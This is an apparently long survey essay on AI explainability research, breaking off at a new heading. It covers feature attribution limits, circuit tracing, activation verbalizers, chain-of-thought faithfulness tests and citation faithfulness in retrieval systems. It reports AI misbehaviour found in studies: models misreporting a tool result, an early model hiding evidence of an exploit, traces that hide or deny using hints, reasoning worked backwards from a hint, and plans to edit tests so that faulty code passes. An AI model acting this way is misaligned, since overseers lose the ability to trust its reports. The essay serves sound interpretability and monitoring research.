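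In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, and some of the explanations barely changed. Šekrst and Geld reasonably conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a method that fails this test explains nothing about the model. A highlighted outline of a bird may look convincing only because the photograph has strong edges there. Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since it can change with the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

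Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. SHAP has both properties. The result also assumes that the model's response to its inputs may have many bends, as a neural network's can. Under these assumptions, for any share given to a feature and any pattern of behaviour near the input as that feature varies, some model has both. Someone who sees only the share can therefore do no better than guess whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

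A system that uses only income shows why. Completeness requires attributing to income the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average. If her score is 20 and the average is 15, income gets 5. As long as those two numbers stay the same, income gets 5 whether her risk score would fall steadily as her income rose past £30,000 or jump at £30,500 because of some quirk in the training data.

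The theorem shows that a misleading model can exist, not that any particular bank uses one. If the system is linear and its features are independent, each share is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so an officer who knows this can recover the direction of the effect. Simplicity alone is not enough, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a failure result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper also finds that scoring such features as a group can avoid the failure. A more direct remedy for the applicant is to run the system again with an income of £31,000.

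### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Suppose the applicant thinks the refusal was a mistake and so does not want to change anything. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods give her little she can use to contest it. They judge the refusal by the bank's own aims. It is wrong in the strongest sense if she would have repaid, and in a weaker sense if her true details make repayment likely enough to meet the bank's threshold.

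People usually spot errors by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the rule of thumb is correct and LIME's formula fits well, it follows only that the system's estimates are wrong for some cases similar to hers. Its estimate for her may still be accurate. A counterfactual input has a similar weakness. If an almost identical applicant would have got the loan, and the two ought to get the same answer, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other applicant's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same limitation in Anchors, a method that identifies conditions under which the decision hardly ever changes. Nearly every model makes some errors, so an error in a similar case is a weak reason to overturn a particular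 decision. In a footnote, they rate a version of Shapley values lower still because it depends heavily on cases very different from that of the person concerned.

They recommend looking for other evidence. The bank may have the wrong income on file. The system may not have used all the relevant facts, such as the dated drafts a student can produce when software flags an essay for cheating. Or equally good models may give different results for her. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models with the same data and procedure, varying only details such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would have approved her. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That seems a good reason for a person to review the file again, though hardly enough by itself to reverse the refusal.

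Their argument does not cover disputes about the bank's standards, which they set aside. If the bank refused her partly because many of her neighbours have defaulted, she may accept that the prediction is sound and still think it unfair to judge her by her address. A reliable attribution showing that the system used her postcode would then give her the evidence she needs.

### Tracing a computation inside the model

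A large language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn how it works by changing them one at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify the steps of the model's computation. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers call these patterns features, although they are inside the model and not part of the input.

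Šekrst and Geld take their standard for a good explanation from work published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which, and it showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to the answer "Austin". The graph was only a hypothesis, so the team tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California feature in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not stood for the state, or if the model had reached Austin by another route, the change should not have had this effect.

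The same researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One process estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is a valid, checkable justification for 95, but it does not match the traced computation. Finding out how often models misdescribe their own work would take separate experiments. The traced account also supports predictions that the school method does not. For example, disrupting the last-digit process should spoil that digit but leave the rough size of the answer intact.

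Tracing is limited because researchers build the graph from a replacement model, which they train to imitate the original with parts that people can read. The features therefore belong to the replacement, which could match the original's outputs while working differently. Interventions reduce this worry because researchers observe the results in the original model, which did answer "Sacramento". Each graph also takes a lot of human effort, too much to make one for each of the billions of times a day that people use a deployed model.

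### Putting activations into words

A newer method could produce plain-English explanations with much less work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, is used to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. For three Claude models, the reconstruction error was 60–80% lower than it would be from always guessing the average activation.

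That objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The description stays in fluent English because the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style. Descriptions often include false details about the text the model was reading, and the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

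They did so themselves in another arithmetic case, in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that figure. An attribution graph supported this account, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Although the user got the correct answer, the model misreported the tool's result, and only the causal explanation shows why.

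Šekrst and Geld argue that these systems identify activations without explaining them. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about the words alone. The part about softening bad news is the explanation, but one could delete it, or replace it with a false purpose whose wording produces nearly the same reconstruction, without lowering the score.

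They conclude that an explanation needs an independent check that could refute it. Changing Texas to California was such a check, because the explanation would have been wrong if the model had still answered "Austin". Reconstruction doesn't provide this kind of check, because a false account of what an activation does can score as well as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this, since they also intervened. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.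 Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but deny that it shows the activation is a belief about rewards, because editing a stored copy of the instructions would have the same effect. That seems correct, but a developer who only wants to stop the behaviour may not need to know whether the activation is a belief or a copy.

The objection matters more when there is nothing to check the descriptions against. Developers want these tools most for finding hidden aims, or for telling whether a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. To check descriptions of the second kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic and manipulated the relevant activations. The descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that tracked only how artificial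 a prompt looks would have passed all three checks. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers commonly use the method to audit models before release. In one audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a system and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That may well be true, but reconstruction cannot confirm this kind of claim about purpose.

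Other results are mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, could use its descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models that had been given extra training to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how these models' activations differed from those of the original models revealed the word in most cases. The researchers knew each word, so they could tell when a description was wrong, but finding a word in the activations does not show what the model does with it.

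### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several different explanations of the same behaviour can also pass the same demanding check. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every candidate circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 different interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations.

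They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 placements between them, so interventions do not always single out one explanation. Wider networks allowed even more explanations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem.

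Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it lets people predict and control the model. This standard would satisfy the pragmatists and may satisfy an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually used.

Another reply is that the circuits may be partial maps of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models on a task that requires continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the words in the task were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one set of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The method also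 detected real differences in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two distinct rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers often use for such work. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure success, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. Mahale then converted each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited the early layers of the network, and the second most common credited the late layers.

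Much of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they included, the figure fell to 27%, against 38% for randomly drawn circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information. But they behaved differently when he tested what they do, so he rejects the idea that they are interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

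The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. Neither tested a current frontier model, and Mahale covered only one model and one task. For now, a claim about a circuit deserves more trust if it holds across several reasonable ways of finding the circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs. It also found, in language models from three families, that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The uncertain answers are probably also the ones people most want explained.

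## Tests of what models say about their own answers

Anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer. The model's reply, in ordinary language, is called a self-explanation. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Readers cannot tell from either text alone whether it describes what produced the answer. Researchers therefore change the question in a controlled way and compare the effect on the answer with what the model writes in its self-explanation or reasoning trace.

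### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often picked that letter for the new question, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

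Most later tests put the hint into words. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, but answers B when the same question begins with "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B". Nothing else has changed, so the professor's opinion made the difference, which makes it a cause on Woodward's account. If the trace then derives B from chemistry alone, it omits this cause, and a reader who believed the trace would expect B with or without the hint. The omission therefore counts as unfaithfulness, and testers can detect it without looking inside the model or judging the chemistry.

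In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time when the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint but denied seeing one.

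Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, including some from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five hints given in words moved the answer to that option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in its trace in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

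Young also scored the traces with a second method, which searched for keywords and used a panel of three other judge models only for traces where it found none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
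| The question's metadata give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor in its trace, say it will work the problem out independently and then choose the professor's option. Other differences between tests can also change the figure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, against 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from such a test therefore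 means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint helps. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since most tests plant hints that lead to wrong answers, their results may not apply to the useful cues that models pick up in ordinary work.

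Most users read the final answer and not the trace. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes the gap to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possibility is that final answers are short and seldom describe how the model reached them. Either way, the person who asked the question would rarely learn about the hint. Young did not test any of the closed models that most people now use, so it is an open question whether they show the same gap.

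### What a missing hint can mean

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful, even though every readable account has to leave something out. They repeated the test on three small models, where it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Then they ran two other tests on the traces that had failed.

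One test replaces the whole reasoning trace with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to it. The other makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested by unlearning passed. The ellipsis test was stricter than the unlearning test for this model but more lenient for Gemma-3-4B. Sun also doubts that any single measure is enough for all tasks.

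These results do not contradict the planted-hint test. The ellipsis and unlearning tests show whether the written steps affected the answer, but not whether those steps leave anything out. A trace can affect the answer and still omit something that influenced it. For example, the professor's opinion might distort the chemistry reasoning, which might then lead the model to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that does not. Even traces that never mentioned the hint carried some of its influence.

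They also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, it was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava see the first result as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is only compression. They may be right, but a model can reach 0.9 even if it mentions the hint in few of its traces. If all questions were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, and somebody who read one trace would find no mention of the hint about seven times in eight.

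Some reasoning traces are plainly false. The Anthropic team that traced the addition of 36 and 59 also gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Lack of space does not excuse a step that the model made up to reach a given result.

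Researchers can also test traces without planting anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed single objects from photographs and showed the original and edited versions to eight open-source models. The traces sometimes omitted objects whose removal strongly shifted the model's answer and mentioned objects whose removal made little difference. Explanations that the models wrote after answering tracked these effects better than traces they wrote beforehand, so writing a trace before the answer does not by itself make it more faithful.

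### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A planted hint is informative only if the model follows it, and newer models increasingly do not. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an explanation's simulatability, meaning what it lets an observer predict. This is the second of the two properties that Zerilli asked of an explanation.

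In a typical case, a model reads a description of an employee, predicts whether she will leave the company soon, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer and a counterfactual input, here a description of a slightly different employee. It guesses what the first model would answer for the new employee, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers for the new employee, which shows whether the guesses were right.

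If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

Suppose predictors get 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 79 right with them. They gain 9 correct guesses out of a possible 30, so NSG is 9/30 = 0.30. This gain is net, so the explanations might have corrected 14 guesses and spoiled 5. A score of 1 means that the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means that they don't change accuracy, and a negative score means that they reduce it. Dividing by the possible gain makes scores comparable across models that are easier or harder to predict. For example, a rise from 90 to 93 correct guesses also scores 0.30.

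The score depends heavily on which changed questions the predictor is given. A model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. A follow-up question about whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the predictor knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven sets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, incomes and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of artificial dilemmas for self-driving cars.

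They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the guesses of five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, both small models. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. The gain from Claude Opus 4.5's explanations was 28.4%. Among the very small models, larger ones tended to give better explanations, but there was no such trend among the large commercial models.

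The gain varied widely by task and model. Across all models it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that a changed question would get a changed answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 or 12.

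To test whether any sensible explanation would have done as well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the substitute came from a stronger model.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having been at the company for less than three years, and Sonnet on her low pay at her age and level of education. The changed question described a similar woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that this woman would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed the answer to the changed question correctly when they had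 the model's own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is real but modest. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations by outsiders, so most of the benefit did not depend on who wrote the explanation. A model could produce the remaining gain without observing its own workings. For example, GPT-5.2 may have learned in training that new employees tend to leave. That belief would shape its first prediction, its explanation and its next prediction, even if the model drew on the belief again to write the explanation and had no record of how it reached its first answer.

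### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong when they have it. Among the ten models with reported figures, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The definition includes explanations for which the predictors would have guessed wrong anyway, so some may just come from cases that were hard to predict.

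One clear example involves a self-driving car with failed brakes. Going straight would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, while swerving would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers of deaths it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and also reversed its choice after the swap.

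The men died in both versions. A preference for saving women would fit both choices, and neither explanation hinted at it. One answer to each version from each model cannot prove such a preference, since models' answers sometimes vary at random. But the principle of staying on course cannot have determined both choices.

An income question gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation cited mainly her occupation and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. The experiment changed race and marital status together, so it does not show which mattered. Across all the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, and more common when education or occupation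 did. The data as a whole therefore do not suggest that models conceal prejudice, although single cases like this one might. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of putting complicated judgments into words.

### Whether prediction reveals the cause

A language model's only input is text, so changing that text is an intervention in Woodward's sense. An explanation that lets people correctly predict how the model will respond to changed text therefore meets much of Woodward's standard, which is a rule that still holds when the inputs change. An explanation can do this without describing the process inside the model. For example, the school method of addition predicts almost perfectly what a model will answer to a sum like 36 + 59, although researchers who traced the model's computation found that it worked differently.

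Even at the level of inputs, good predictions can rest on the wrong factor, as in Zerilli's example of predicting reoffending from race. In staff records where low pay and junior posts go together, a model might respond only to pay but explain its answers by rank. Asking about an executive on very low pay would expose this, but Mayne and colleagues give that case as an example of the unrealistic questions that other methods produce. Avoiding such questions makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model will judge next month's employees, but a developer looking for the cause of its answers should include them.

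An accurate explanation can also fail to help anyone predict a model's next choice. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one option arbitrarily because the instructions forced it to choose. Even if that was true, the method would have scored the explanation no higher than one with no content.

A high score also doesn't indicate whether the answers are right. Gemma 3 27B had the third-highest gain of the 18 models, but it was right only 49.5% of the time on the six sets with known answers. Across all models, explanations given with high stated confidence helped predictors more than those given with low confidence, but the confident answers were not correct more often.

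### The argument over reasoning traces

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not an explanation unless somebody has checked it against the model's behaviour or workings. They set four conditions. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its negation could change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on a factor missing from the trace. The trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the subject.

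The last condition is odd because, applied literally, it would disqualify a faithful record of a mistake, such as Llama's working for the beam on two supports. Barez and colleagues admit that it is not strict, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The other three conditions identify real failures. In one, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm without comment and gets the correct 30 cm. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, so something outside them must have produced the 13. A careful reader can notice this inconsistency, but a shortcut that leaves a coherent trace, as in the addition case, may be detectable only by examining the model's internals.

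The paper mainly criticizes how people use traces. Out of 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought, 217 based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the trace showed the model's real reasoning. So did 14 of the 35 medical papers. These counts are estimates because they rely on GPT-4o, now an old model, to sort excerpts into categories.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young attributes a similar point to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish between requiring a trace to mirror the computation and the weaker requirement that it correlate with behaviour that matters for safety. If a trace contains a plan to edit a test so that faulty code passes, a supervisor has good reason to inspect the code, even if the trace leaves other things out. The absence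 of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model did not cheat, because it may have cheated without mentioning it. According to Young, when further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Barez and colleagues are closer to the other side than their paper's title suggests, since they recommend continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring. They object to presenting an unchecked trace as an account of why the model gave its answer. The evidence supports both that objection and METR's view that an incomplete trace can still be worth reading. How much warning traces give may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026.

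A model's reasoning trace may not be the best text for predicting its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for users improved predictions more than the raw traces did. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

### Three doubtful assumptions, and a further standard

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that the usual tests suit language models. Many of these tests change or delete parts of the input and observe the output. Such tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three fail.

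The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question more than once. The prediction assumption is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. A language model may instead ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models have continued to classify the sentiment of a text after researchers deleted every word that expressed sentiment.

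These problems are serious for tests that delete words, but less serious for the two tests at the centre of this debate. A planted-hint test compares a model with itself, so it needs no assumptions about how two models reason. Random variation could still look like the effect of a hint, but repeated runs would guard against that. Mayne and colleagues repeated their questions for two models. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have reached an NSG of 77.8%, far above the 35.6% achieved with its explanations, so randomness was not the main obstacle. When they reworded the instructions for the same model, the gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. Their method also changes features together, so it does not treat them as independent.

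Herrewijnen and colleagues largely leave simulatability aside. They also concede that if deleting the words an answer is attributed to doesn't change the answer, that is evidence against the explanation. Their criticism is therefore a good reason to repeat runs and use realistic changes, but not to stop testing.

They also propose a standard of actionability, which is how far an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. A faithful explanation may fail this standard because it is too technical or irrelevant to the task. They say actionability complements faithfulness and is "not a substitute for it", because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

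The same paper also suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh rather than as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is compatible with the paper's warning because the doctor wants a justification, which she can check against the patient's file. The warning applies to somebody like the refused loan applicant, who would waste her savings on clearing her debts if they had not caused the refusal.

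A doctor who consults a model cannot take its argument for an answer on trust, even when the answer is correct. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* reports experiments in which models were given a question and its correct answer and had to explain why the answer was correct. Their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions the same models had answered correctly on their own. Many explanations left out key facts or used faulty reasoning to reach the answer the models had been given.

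## Controlled tests of whether cited sources support and shape an answer

A doctor who cannot rely on a model's argument can ask for its sources and read them. Many AI systems now cite a source after nearly every sentence. The model may have taken the sentence from that source, or written it from memory and then found a source that agrees. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers alter the sources, ask the question again and see what changes.

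### How a citation gets into an answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program looks through documents split into short passages and picks the few passages that best match the question. The model receives the question and the numbered passages and writes an answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used 100-word passages, which people can check quickly, and usually gave the model five.

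The model can add the passage numbers as it writes, or the system can attach citations after the answer is finished. In one of Gao and colleagues' set-ups, the model answers without seeing any passages, and a search program then attaches the closest-matching passage to each statement.

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement it is attached to. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful only if it is correct, the source was among the retrieved documents, and the source had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the fact from the document. If the model produced the answer first and then searched for a document that agreed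 with it, the citation is post-rationalized. The model might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is also incorrect.

Wallat and colleagues regard all citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design. This is slightly too strong by their own definition, because a model may read the passages before it writes, and the later search may happen to attach the one it used. But neither this procedure nor asking the model to cite as it writes ensures that the cited passage is one the model used.

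### Counting how much the sources support

Gao and colleagues measure support with two scores, which a separate language model computes by classifying whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions. The statement must have that full support, and the cited passage must either support the statement alone or be needed for the passages to support it together.

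Take an invented three-sentence answer, built around an example from Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*:

| Statement | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinshasa lies on the Congo River. | One that says so | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| There was a coup in the capital of the DR Congo on 28 March 2004. | One that says Kinshasa is the capital, one that reports a coup in Kinshasa on that date, and one about Kinshasa's music | Yes | 2 of 3 |
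| It was over by the evening. | One that gives only the city's population | No | 0 of 1 |

The recall is 2/3, or 67%, and the precision is 3/5, or 60%. The passage about music lowers the precision although it misleads nobody. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that this may penalize extra citations too harshly, and that some statements need no citation. Neither score measures whether the passages are true, so a false statement that cites a false passage supporting it gets full marks.

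Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models for missing citations, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly. When one passage was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it every time. When the answer depended on a chain of two to four passages, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the needed passages and Llama-3.3 70B cited 49.1%. Models were most likely to omit the earlier passages in the chain. In the Congo example, a model making this error would cite the report of the coup but not the passage that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. A reader who doesn't know the capital could not confirm the answer from the report alone.

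Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards, mostly using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On Gao and colleagues' questions, the more elaborate methods covered 37% of the reference sources when citing during writing and 75% when citing afterwards. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage, while citing afterwards scored 75% and 74%. Two annotators from a university library checked samples by hand and found every claim properly backed in 69% of the answers with citations added during writing and 78% of those with citations added afterwards.

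The FEVER figures are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and their definition of recall sounds the same as coverage. If they are the same, correctness could not exceed 43% when coverage is 27%. The methods also differ in more than when they cite. Saxena and colleagues still recommend citing after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses, which Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful by design. The two papers can disagree so sharply because Saxena and colleagues tested only whether sources supported the answer, not whether the model used them.

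### Planting words in the wrong passage

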